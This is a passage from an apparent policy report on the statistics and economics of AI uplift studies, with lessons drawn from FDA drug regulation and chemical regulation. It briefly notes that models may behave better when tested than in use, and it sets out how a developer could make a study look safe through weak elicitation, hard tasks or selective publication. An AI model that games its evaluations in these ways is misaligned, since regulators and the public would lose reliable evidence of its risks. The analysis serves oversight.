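| 150 | 95% | 50% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 25% | 62% | 5% |
| 680 | 95% | 3% | 90% | 5% |

Under the release default, extra participants never help the developer. A harmless model has a 95% chance of release whatever the study's size, because that chance depends only on the test's false-positive rate. If the model doubles participants' success rate, each additional participant makes the study more likely to detect the effect. The developer therefore does best with the smallest study, even without knowing which kind of model it has.

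Under the restriction default, increasing a study from 75 to 680 people per arm raises a harmless model's chance of unrestricted release from 25% to 90%. The extra 1,210 people would cost about $15 million at the laboratory trial's average of $12,400 each. If an unrestricted release is worth $1 billion, the larger study adds about $650 million to the developer's expected profit. A developer whose model doubles participants' success rate gains nothing from the larger study, because its chance of unrestricted release stays at 5%. If the model more than doubles the success rate, a larger study lowers that chance further.

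*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves a general version of this for a restriction default. In its model, a company pays a fixed cost plus a cost per participant, and earns revenue only if its results pass the regulator's test. A company whose product is worse than the existing standard always does best with the smallest trial the rules permit. A company with a better product weighs the cost of each extra participant against a higher chance of approval.

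### When it pays to test an unsafe product

Economists treat sponsor-run testing as a principal-agent problem, in which a regulator (the principal) has to rely on a sponsor (the agent) that knows more about the product and wants it approved whether or not it is good.

Suppose a sponsor knows that its product is unsafe. A study costs *C*, approval brings a profit of *R*, and an unsafe product passes with probability *p*. If the sponsor runs the study, it gains *pR* − *C* on average. If it stays out, it gains nothing. So it runs the study whenever

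p > C ÷ R

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) turns this into a rule that regulators should set the false-pass probability at the ratio of the trial's cost to the sponsor's benefit from approval. Sponsors that know their products are bad then have no reason to apply. For an average drug in Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, the ratio is about 15%, based on a cost of $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million (Tetenov, 2017, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*). For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the ratio is 2.7%. If a single test decided approval, the conventional 5% would therefore be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lax for a top-selling one.

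Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it runs the same trial even though it expects to fail. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial has 80% power to detect the effective ones, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

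An uplift trial costs much less than a Phase III trial, so a developer with an unsafe model risks less money by running one in the hope of a false pass. If the trial costs $2 million and unrestricted release is worth $1 billion, that developer is deterred only if the probability of a false pass is below 0.2%. At the conventional 5%, it would spend $2 million for an expected return of $50 million. If it could repeat the trial until it passed and report only the last attempt, it would need 20 trials on average, costing $40 million in total.

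Requiring two passes helps, but how much depends on when the developer pays for the trials. An unsafe model would pass two independent tests with 5% error rates 0.25% of the time, a chance worth $2.5 million on average. A developer that had to pay for both trials in advance would spend $4 million and lose money. One that could wait for the first result before paying for the second would spend only $2.1 million on average, so the bluff would still earn it an average of $400,000.

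Bates and colleagues propose tying the permitted profit to the strength of the evidence. The regulator scores the data with an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is unsafe, and caps the sponsor's profit at the trial's cost multiplied by the score. A sponsor with an unsafe product then can't expect to earn more than it spent on the trial. A $2 million trial would need a score of 500 to permit $1 billion in profit, and an unsafe product reaches 500 in at most one trial out of 500. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to sponsors that watch the results arrive and choose when to stop. It uses scores for which an unsafe product's chance of *ever* reaching 500 is still at most one in 500. Capping the profit from an AI model would be hard, but a regulator could instead let the developer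 offer the model more widely as evidence accumulates, much as a drug regulator can widen a licence.

All these calculations assume that a product stays off the market unless it passes. If products can be released by default, a developer with an unsafe model can skip the study and keep the $1 billion. If the law requires a study, the developer can run the smallest one allowed.

### When a strict standard discourages testing

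Demanding more evidence can also lead companies with good products to give up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research bit by bit while an evaluator watches the results. The company applies for approval once the evidence is strong enough, and abandons the project if the results make approval too unlikely to justify the expense of continuing. The evaluator benefits from the research without paying for it, so it wants more research than the company will fund. From society's point of view, the company always gives up too early.

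An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance should choose a more lenient one than it would otherwise set, because this keeps the company researching for longer. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with one in which the company decides when to stop researching and the evaluator can only accept or reject. If research were free and instant, company control would let too many harmful drugs through. But when research is costly or slow enough, company control can be better for society, because the company abandons fewer good drugs and gets good drugs approved sooner.

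That last result applies poorly to dangerous capabilities. Henry and Ottaviani measure social benefit by adding the company's payoff to the evaluator's, so harm to outsiders counts only if the evaluator takes it into account. A possible epidemic would be a strong reason against company control.

Hossain and colleagues find that a strict threshold can keep effective but low-revenue drugs from ever entering a trial. A strict standard would discourage some AI developers in the same way. In the running example, excluding a 1.3-fold rise would take about 9,400 people, or about $117 million at the laboratory trial's cost per participant. A developer with $1 billion at stake could pay that, but one with $50 million at stake would give up even if its model were harmless. Time may matter more than money to AI developers, since several models can be released before a large trial ends.

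### Where the models fit AI badly

The $1 billion figure overstates the value of passing if a developer that fails the test can still release its model with safeguards. Suppose those safeguards would cost it $20 million in engineering and lost customers. Passing is then worth only $20 million, which raises the break-even false-pass probability from 0.2% to 10%, so a test with the usual 5% false-pass probability is enough to deter a bluff.

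Most of these models also assume that the sponsor knows how good its product is. AI developers often don't, and the laboratory trial surprised most of the specialists who had made forecasts about it. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, shows that his rule can still work when sponsors are unsure, provided that profit does not rise at an increasing rate with quality. It fails in his example of a sponsor that thinks its product is 90% likely to be bad and worth nothing, and 10% likely to be excellent and worth 10 units. Testing costs half a unit. The sponsor gains 0.34 units on average by testing, while the regulator loses 0.06, because the small chance of a very large profit makes it worthwhile to test products that are probably bad. AI companies that hope for very large profits from a few models may be in a similar position.

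Tetenov also assumes, in his main results, that products that are better for the regulator earn their sponsors at least as much as worse ones. The reverse may be true of AI models. The knowledge of biology that makes a model valuable to a pharmaceutical company could also make it useful to an attacker, so the developer of the most dangerous model may have the most to gain from a false pass. A regulator would then have to base the false-pass probability on the most profitable unsafe model rather than an average one.

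Sponsors' attitudes to risk matter less. Bates and colleagues show that a test that deters a sponsor who cares only about average profit also deters a cautious one, although it may deter some cautious sponsors with good products. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) derives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistaken when sponsors are sensitive to risk.

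A more serious difficulty is that the regulator in these models chooses the test and knows how often an unsafe product will pass. AI developers design many of their own studies, so they can affect how often an unsafe product passes without changing the number of participants.

### Ways to lose power without a smaller sample

A study with 470 people per arm has a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The next table shows how that chance changes if the study keeps all 940 participants but differs in other ways.

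| Design | Success rates without and with the model | Approximate chance of detecting uplift |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 5% and 10% | 90% |
| Correction for ten comparisons | 5% and 10% | 63% |
| Weak elicitation | 5% and 7.5% | 48% |
| Harder task or shorter sessions | 1% and 2% | 35% |
| All of these together | 1% and 1.5% | 3% |

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by training participants to use it or removing its refusals. In the table, weak elicitation means that participants get only half of the extra successes the model could give them. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another noticed that a model was refusing more requests than when the team began designing its study, apparently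 because of an update. A change like this can reduce a long study's power even if no one on the research team chose it.

Short sessions and hard tasks leave few successes to compare. They also give people less chance to learn how to use the model, so the ratio itself may shrink.

The economic justification for correcting for multiple comparisons depends on who benefits from a positive finding. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, studies settings such as drug approval, where a sponsor gains by finding an effect. If testing ten hypotheses costs the same as testing one, the sponsor has an incentive to test ten in the hope that one succeeds by chance, and a correction such as Bonferroni's removes that advantage. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed. In a difference test for uplift, the developer gains when the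 study finds no effect. A correction like the one OpenAI used then guards the developer against false findings of uplift, which it already has no incentive to seek.

Withholding results weakens the evidence as a whole. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Security is a good reason to withhold a protocol, but publishing only some results can mislead readers. If a model doubles participants' success rate and a developer runs two studies with 75 people per arm, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will show no significant effect. If the developer publishes only that one, readers see a null result, even though the two studies together might have shown uplift.

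A restriction default fixes some of these incentives. It gives the developer a reason to avoid unnecessary corrections, because they make a rule-out test harder to pass. It also discourages very hard tasks if the margin is a ratio, but encourages them if the margin is in percentage points. Excluding a rise of five points takes about 330 people per arm when 5% succeed unaided but only about 70 when 1% do, so a developer could pass by choosing a task that almost nobody can finish. Weak elicitation favours the developer under either default, since it makes the two arms look alike.

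Developers could also gain from their choice of participants. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment on strategic sample selection in which some people played researchers seeking approval and others played evaluators. Those playing researchers manipulated their samples much as theory predicted and benefited from being able to do so, while the evaluators departed from the theory considerably more. A developer could benefit in the same way by recruiting people with little experience of AI for an uplift study, although such people are sometimes the right ones to study.

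Competition may strengthen all of these pressures. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing as a search for the highest level of danger a system can reach. In their model, imperfect tests can miss danger but not overstate it, so the estimate is a lower bound. Weaker tests push the estimate further below the truth and delay the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues warn that while testing is voluntary, a race between developers could discourage strong methods. Their simulations show the effects of weak testing but don't measure how often developers choose it.

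### What medicine shows about sponsors

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research comparing industry-sponsored studies with others for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

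*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides more recent evidence in the same direction. Among its industry-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and about 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are an unusual group, however, and successful ones may attract more citations.

Even without biased research, sponsored trials should succeed more often if companies test only the products they believe in, as Tetenov's model predicts when the test deters bluffing. But the review also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Choosing better products would not explain this, because it would not make authors describe their results less faithfully. The finding rests on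 only six papers, and the upper end of its interval is close to 1.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the difference between sponsored and independent studies. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said in a 2017 University of Sydney statement that there was no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases". An uplift study could therefore pass a checklist covering randomisation and blinding even if its sponsor had influenced it in other ways.

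None of these figures shows that sponsors run smaller studies. The review mainly compared whether results were favourable. Nineteen papers examined effect sizes, but according to Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to combine them. A drug company trying to prove efficacy has a reason to want *more* power because it needs a significant result, whereas a developer under a release default needs to avoid one. So the medical evidence supports the general claim that sponsorship can affect research, but the claim about sample size still depends on the incentive argument.

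The evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic and Amazon both reported uplift from their own models, which a developer that cared only about favourable findings would not have done. There are too few uplift studies to make a comparison like the Cochrane review's.

### Reasons to pay for a larger study

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, liability and damage to a company's reputation. Liability can be added by subtracting the expected cost of harm, *H*, from the profit, so that a bluff is profitable when *p*(*R* − *H*) > *C*. With a $2 million trial, $1 billion of profit and a 5% false-pass probability, *H* would have to exceed $960 million to deter the developer. Liability for a catastrophe could be far larger than that, but the developer would multiply it by the chance that a catastrophe happens and a court holds the developer responsible, and it can't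 pay out more than it owns.

Concern for reputation gives developers a reason to run good studies only if outsiders can tell good studies from poor ones. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the documents developers publish about their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Without such details, critics can't fault a developer for a weak design.

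A developer may also want to know for its own purposes whether its model has a dangerous capability. Amazon, for instance, used its finding on radiological plans to decide which safeguards to add. A study too small to detect the problem would not have shown Amazon what it needed to fix.

A developer that fears a false alarm may also have reason to run a larger study. With 75 people per arm and 5% succeeding unaided, only a difference of at least seven or eight percentage points is significant. If the true uplift is five points, any significant result will exaggerate it. With 470 per arm, a difference of about three points is enough, so the estimate will usually be closer to the truth. But a developer can also reduce false alarms with a stricter significance threshold, which adds no expense and lowers power.

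The value of a study's answer depends on whether it could change what the developer does. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost it $200 million on average. Without a study, it should add the safeguards, because skipping them has an expected cost of $40 million. A perfect study would let it skip them in the 80% of cases where the model is harmless, saving $16 million on average, enough to pay for a trial of well over a thousand people. If the safeguards cost only $1 million, the study would save at most $800,000 on average, less than the cost of the 153-person laboratory trial.

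If a developer will add safeguards whatever the result, it saves nothing by measuring uplift first. Adding safeguards under uncertainty, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, is a cautious policy that protects the public, but it also removes much of the developer's own reason to find out how large the uplift is. Others would still benefit from knowing, including governments and the developers of open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards. They don't share the cost of the study unless somebody arranges it.

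### Incentive is not intent

A small study's benefit to its sponsor does not prove that the sponsor wanted it small. Marcus thought that OpenAI had probably underreported its significant result by accident, even though the statistical correction it used made GPT-4 look safer. OpenAI's stated reasons for not recruiting more people would also apply to an independent institute. The laboratory trial lost most of its planned power only because its tasks proved so hard.

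The investigators in the varicose vein trial enrolled far too few patients, which made a significant result less likely, and people testing a treatment seldom want that. Small trials are common in medicine even where large ones would serve the researchers better, so a small sample alone is weak evidence of a developer's motive. Planning records would be better evidence, for example if they showed that the developer commissioned a power calculation and then ignored it, or decided to stop recruiting just as uplift began to appear.

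## How does drug regulation divide the burden?

American drug companies pay for the trials of their products and can't sell a drug until they show that it works. Few trials before approval are large enough to rule out rare or slow harms, so in some cases the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, has split the work into two stages. The company rules out a large increase in risk before approval and a smaller one afterwards, when patients are already taking the drug. The FDA set both limits on the increase in risk itself, while most AI uplift studies have left the choice of limit open.

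### What a company must show

Drug companies did not always bear the burden. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale but could not block their sale beforehand, as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI* (2024). Review before sale began in the 1930s.

The U.S. Congress went further in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. No company may ship a new drug across state lines until the government has approved it. The government must refuse approval if the company has not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, if the results do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its label claims. Congress defined substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations,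 including clinical ones, by qualified experts.

An inconclusive trial of effectiveness counts against the drug company, but an inconclusive comparison of side effects does not necessarily do so. Congress required proof of safety without specifying a sample size, statistical power or maximum acceptable risk. A company could therefore run trials large enough to show that its drug worked and still have little chance of detecting a rare harm.

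Removing a drug is also harder than refusing to approve it. The government must withdraw approval if new evidence, weighed with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, so the company still formally carries the burden of persuasion. But officials have to make that finding, normally after giving the company notice and a chance of a hearing, and somebody has to produce the new evidence. The 1962 amendments required companies to keep records and report clinical experience, which is much less work than running another trial.

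### The rule of three

Suppose that *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit for the risk is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small risks p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 300, very close to the 299 attempts without a success that an evaluator needs to put a model's success rate below 1%.

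A company that has given its drug to 1,500 people without a case of liver failure can set an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the risk. At that rate, there would be 2,000 cases if a million people later took the drug. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients, also without a case.

The rule works best for harms that hardly ever occur without the drug. Heart attacks are common among older patients anyway, so a trial can detect a drug's contribution only as an excess over a control group, which takes far more people. If 2% of patients would have a heart attack without the drug, ruling out an excess of 1 in 500 takes about 84,000 people per arm, at a one-sided error rate of 5% and 90% power. Few companies could run such a trial before selling the drug, so patients either wait for it or take it while the risk is still uncertain.

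### Rofecoxib and the power to order trials

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows how long the uncertainty can last when nobody has to resolve it. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. A year later, the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* reports a heart attack rate of 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen.

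The trial had no placebo arm, so the fivefold difference could have arisen even if rofecoxib was harmless. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the investigators suggested naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to request more safety testing, but it did not. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes went onto the label in April 2002.

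The answer came in September 2004 from a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Unlike the earlier trial, it had a placebo arm. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports that patients on rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, more than four years after the FDA had received the first warning.

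More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies that number by the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to estimate a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This estimate is probably much too high, because at the rates in the polyp trial an excess of 16 per 1,000 takes a little over two years to build up, and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. Even a tenth of the estimate would be 130,000 events.

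The FDA's limited legal powers were part of the problem. A 2003 law had widened its authority to monitor trials after approval but not its authority to order them, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Requirements for Post Marketing Studies and Clinical Trials*. In 2007, after several well-publicised withdrawals, Congress gave the agency broad power to order such trials. The FDA can now require a study at approval, or later if new safety information appears. According to its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments Legislative Background*, it may do so to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest that one may exist.

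This keeps the burden of production on the company after approval but doesn't change the default, because the drug normally stays on sale while the study runs. The company therefore has little reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments and submitted another eight for review, and the other 60% were outstanding.

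### Two margins for diabetes drugs

The FDA's most explicit attempt to divide the burden began with another suspected heart risk. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, attribute the attempt mainly to rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed diabetes drug that one analysis had linked to heart attacks. Companies had been winning approval for such drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, which is little evidence of how they affect the heart.

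The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for companies, introduced a rule-out test with two margins. A company compares the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease in people on the new drug with the rate in a control group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates determines what happens next.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
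|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company should run another large trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company must generally run a trial afterwards to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

In the second and third cases, the drug's overall benefits must also justify its risks. The guidance is only a recommendation, but the trial after approval is a legal requirement under the 2007 law.

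The guidance does not state how much evidence this takes. In trials of this kind, the precision depends on the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths rather than the number of patients. If the arms are equal in size and the drug has no effect on the heart, the total number of events needed to exclude a ratio of *M* is about

D = 4(zα + zβ)² ÷ (ln M)²

With a two-sided 95% interval (zα = 1.96) and 90% power, excluding a ratio of 1.8 requires 122 events, and excluding 1.3 requires 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that is about 6,100 patient-years for 1.8 and about 31,000 for 1.3.

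So the company has to supply a fifth of the evidence before it can sell the drug and the rest later, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. A drug that raises the risk by 80% has only a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, but one that raises it by 30% would pass with 122 events about 44% of the time. That second drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing the later trial, but by then people may have been taking it for years.

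These standards are stricter than those at least one sponsor had chosen earlier. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability*, which describes a study of the diabetes drug Cycloset, gives the criteria for heart risk as a margin of 1.5, a one-sided error rate of 5% and at least 62% power. The planners expected 103 to 113 events.

The FDA also made it harder to pass with a weak study. It asked companies to include older and sicker patients, because they have more heart attacks and are likely to use the drug. Trials would probably have to run for at least two years instead of the usual three to six months, and an independent committee would decide which events counted without knowing who had received the drug. Even a result within the margin could be inadequate. For example, the FDA would not be reassured by an estimated ratio of 1.5 with an upper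 limit just under 1.8. The lower limit would be about 1.25, so the trial would rule out an 80% increase in risk but still show that the drug was harmful.

Boehringer Ingelheim's trial of empagliflozin illustrates what followed. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial* shows that the planners took their margin of 1.3 from the guidance, so the trial was designed to exclude a 30% increase in risk. They set four tests in a fixed order, checking for unacceptable harm before looking for benefit. Each test counted only if the earlier ones had succeeded, which limits false positives without the loss of power that a Bonferroni correction causes. The trial treated about 7,000 patients and found a reduction in risk. Its hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.74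 to 0.99.

Other trials found benefits too. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* reports significant reductions in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in all but one trial of empagliflozin's class of drugs, and in all but one trial of a second class, the GLP-1 drugs. No trial of a third class found a difference. The FDA later approved empagliflozin and the GLP-1 drug liraglutide for reducing the risk of death from heart disease, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*.

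But the trials were meant to find harm, and by 2020 none had found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by blocked arteries. Learning this took up to 31,000 patient-years per drug, which looks like a heavy burden. At a 2018 meeting, the FDA's advisers argued that requirements after approval should depend on signs of risk in each drug's data rather than be the same for every drug.

The rule may still have had an effect. A company that suspected its drug harmed the heart had a reason to drop it before paying for a trial it would probably fail, which is the deterrent effect in Tetenov's model. Drugs dropped for that reason never appear among the results. It is also unclear who would have paid to discover the benefits if the FDA had not required the trials.

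In its draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA withdrew the two margins and asked instead for a minimum amount of patient exposure to each drug. Before approval, a company should have at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in its late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 people treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. If a particular safety concern arises before approval, the company may still have to collect enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

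If 2% of patients have an event each year and the control group is the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 160 events across both groups, enough to exclude a 1.7-fold increase in risk with 90% power. So if patients are sick enough, the draft might keep something close to the old standard for approval while dropping the automatic requirement to exclude a 1.3-fold increase afterwards. The company still has to produce a fixed amount of data, but a moderate increase in risk now leads to a further trial only if somebody first sees a sign of it.

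### The asthma trials

The FDA's order to the makers of asthma inhalers is the closest precedent for an uplift study with a margin of two. Long-acting beta-agonists relax the muscles around the airways. Investigators stopped a large trial of one of them, salmeterol, in 2003 after an interim analysis showed a fourfold increase in mortality, according to *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety*. Doctors usually prescribe these drugs with an inhaled steroid, which reduces inflammation, but it was unclear whether the steroid removed the danger. Earlier trials of the combination were too small to tell, and pooled analyses gave conflicting results.

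The FDA (2011) therefore required the manufacturers to run five trials comparing the combination with the steroid alone. Four trials were each to enrol 11,700 adults and teenagers, and the fifth was to enrol 6,200 children. Treatment lasted six months, and the main outcome was any asthma-related hospital admission, intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube) or death.

Each adult trial had 90% power to exclude a doubling of risk, while the children's trial had the same power to exclude a 2.7-fold increase. By the formula above, those margins require 88 and 43 events respectively. The children's trial therefore needed about half as many events, and it was about half the size. A doubling of risk is no less serious for a child, so the difficulty of recruiting children may well have influenced the margin.

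Novartis stopped its trial early when it withdrew its drug from the US market. The FDA (2017) reported that the other four trials, with 41,297 patients in all, met their targets. In the three adult trials together, 116 patients on the combination and 105 on the steroid alone had a serious event, out of about 17,500 in each group. The hazard ratio was 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.44. The manufacturers had agreed on common methods beforehand, so trials that could each exclude a doubling of risk could together exclude a 45% increase.

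In the children's trial, the ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.27. The trial passed because the upper end of the interval was below the margin of 2.7, although the data were still compatible with a doubling of risk. The FDA noted that none of the trials could show that risk did not increase at all.

Even trials of this size gave little information about the worst outcomes. Busse and colleagues (2018), in *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists*, pooled all the adult data, including the few hundred patients from the Novartis trial, and examined only intubations and deaths. Planners had expected an asthma death rate of 0.06% over six months, or about 22 deaths among the 36,010 patients, but only two occurred, both in patients taking the combination. Four patients died or needed intubation, far too few to exclude even a tenfold increase in those outcomes.

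The FDA nevertheless removed its most prominent warning, about asthma-related death, from the labels of the combined drugs. Nearly all the trial evidence concerned hospital admissions. The decision was reasonable, because only about one in 7,200 patients was intubated or died, and patients on the combination had fewer asthma attacks. But it relied on the low absolute risk and on the assumption that admissions and deaths rise together, since the trials could not put a useful limit on how much the combination might multiply the risk of death.

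### Would the same division work for AI?

People keep proposing an "FDA for AI". Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the main argument from incentives. Drug companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to enter the market. AI companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, but they could not do the same with a refusal of approval.

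The drug cases only partly support this argument. The approval requirement dates from 1962, but large trials of heart risk became routine for diabetes drugs only after the FDA set a margin in 2008 for how large an increase in risk companies had to rule out. The duty to show safety did not produce evidence about moderate increases in risk until the FDA set that margin.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug model in its current form fits AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, see which companies are developing it and observe their trials. The FDA knows about a drug trial before the results arrive, so a company cannot easily repeat the trial in secret until the drug passes. AI developers face no comparable scrutiny, and regulators may not even learn that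 a model exists.

Their most serious doubt is that harms from AI are harder to measure than harms from drugs. Drug regulators work with large samples and well-understood harms such as liver damage, while nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an advanced AI model. This objection is weaker for uplift studies than for AI in general. Whether a novice can assemble a piece of DNA is as definite an outcome as a hospital admission, and researchers can count successes in both arms of the study. The uncertainty is about whether someone who can do that task could also carry out an attack.

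Drug trials use such stand-ins too. Blood sugar stood in for the complications of diabetes, and hospital admissions for asthma deaths. Drug researchers can eventually check a stand-in against the outcome they care about, as the heart trials did. But nobody can run a trial in which participants make and release a real virus, so the link between an uplift result and the harm will stay a matter of judgement.

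A drug also stays the same molecule throughout its trials. The asthma trials took about six years from order to results. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval before release. The results of a trial that begins after release might therefore arrive when few people still use the model. Further training, or software that lets a model use tools, can also change what the model can do. Carpenter and Ezell ask when such a change makes a new product that needs its own approval. No developer could keep up with the trials if every change needed approval, but without any new approvals, the model in use would soon differ from the approved one.

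Copying the diabetes margins would also be expensive. In the earlier example of an uplift study, where 5% of people succeed unaided, ruling out a 1.8-fold increase takes about 940 people per arm, a fifth of the number needed to rule out a 1.3-fold increase. At the laboratory trial's cost per participant, the smaller study would cost about $23 million. A developer could perhaps finish it before a major release, but the larger study would make sense only if its result also applied to later models.

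Out of Control blames the late approval of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for thousands of deaths a year, and argues that delaying a widely useful model could do more harm than delaying a drug. It also contrasts the short life of AI models with the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to get from discovery to approval. That comparison overstates the delay caused by the regulator, because most of those years are spent on discovery and trials. Carpenter and Ezell also say that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. This distinction may not help AI developers much, because a long trial delays release no matter who is responsible for it.

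The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a diabetes drug accepts some risk to the heart in exchange for lower blood sugar, and the FDA can weigh the risk and benefit for the same people. The victims of an attack would include people who never used the model and had no say in its release. This makes it harder to justify exposing the public to a moderate risk until a later study is finished, as the two diabetes margins allowed for patients.

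Monitoring after release also gives weaker protection for AI models than for drugs. Rofecoxib's harm built up one patient at a time, and withdrawing the drug ended it. A single successful biological attack could do enormous damage before anybody knew that a model had helped. A period without known attacks would prove little. If 1,000 people had tried to misuse a model and none had succeeded, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of 3 in 1,000. In practice, nobody knows how many people have tried.

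People who want to misuse a model can also get better at it over time by sharing ways around its refusals and combining it with newer tools, whereas patients don't try to make a drug more toxic. An uplift estimate from the month of release may therefore be too low a year later, even if the model has not changed. Models may also behave better under test than in use, a problem that drugs don't have and that Carpenter and Ezell list among the reasons to distrust tests of behaviour.

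Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learning from them. They point out that drug regulation developed over most of a century, alongside advances in statistics and clinical trials. They concede that a gradual approach has a weakness, since drug law often advanced after a disaster and the worst AI risks might leave no good opportunity to learn from one. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more favourable to approval regulation but also recommends putting several supporting measures in place before it applies to the most advanced models.

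## How does chemical regulation divide the burden?

Chemical regulators have tried putting the burden on the government and on companies. For 40 years, the main US law required the government to show that a chemical might be dangerous before demanding tests, and the government demanded very few. The EU requires companies to supply data before they sell a chemical, but many of the files they submitted were incomplete. The most useful lesson for AI comes from toxicologists, who have found a way to stop small studies from making a chemical look safe.

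### The American catch-22

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the US market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing them under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. To require tests, the EPA had to find either that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The agency also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

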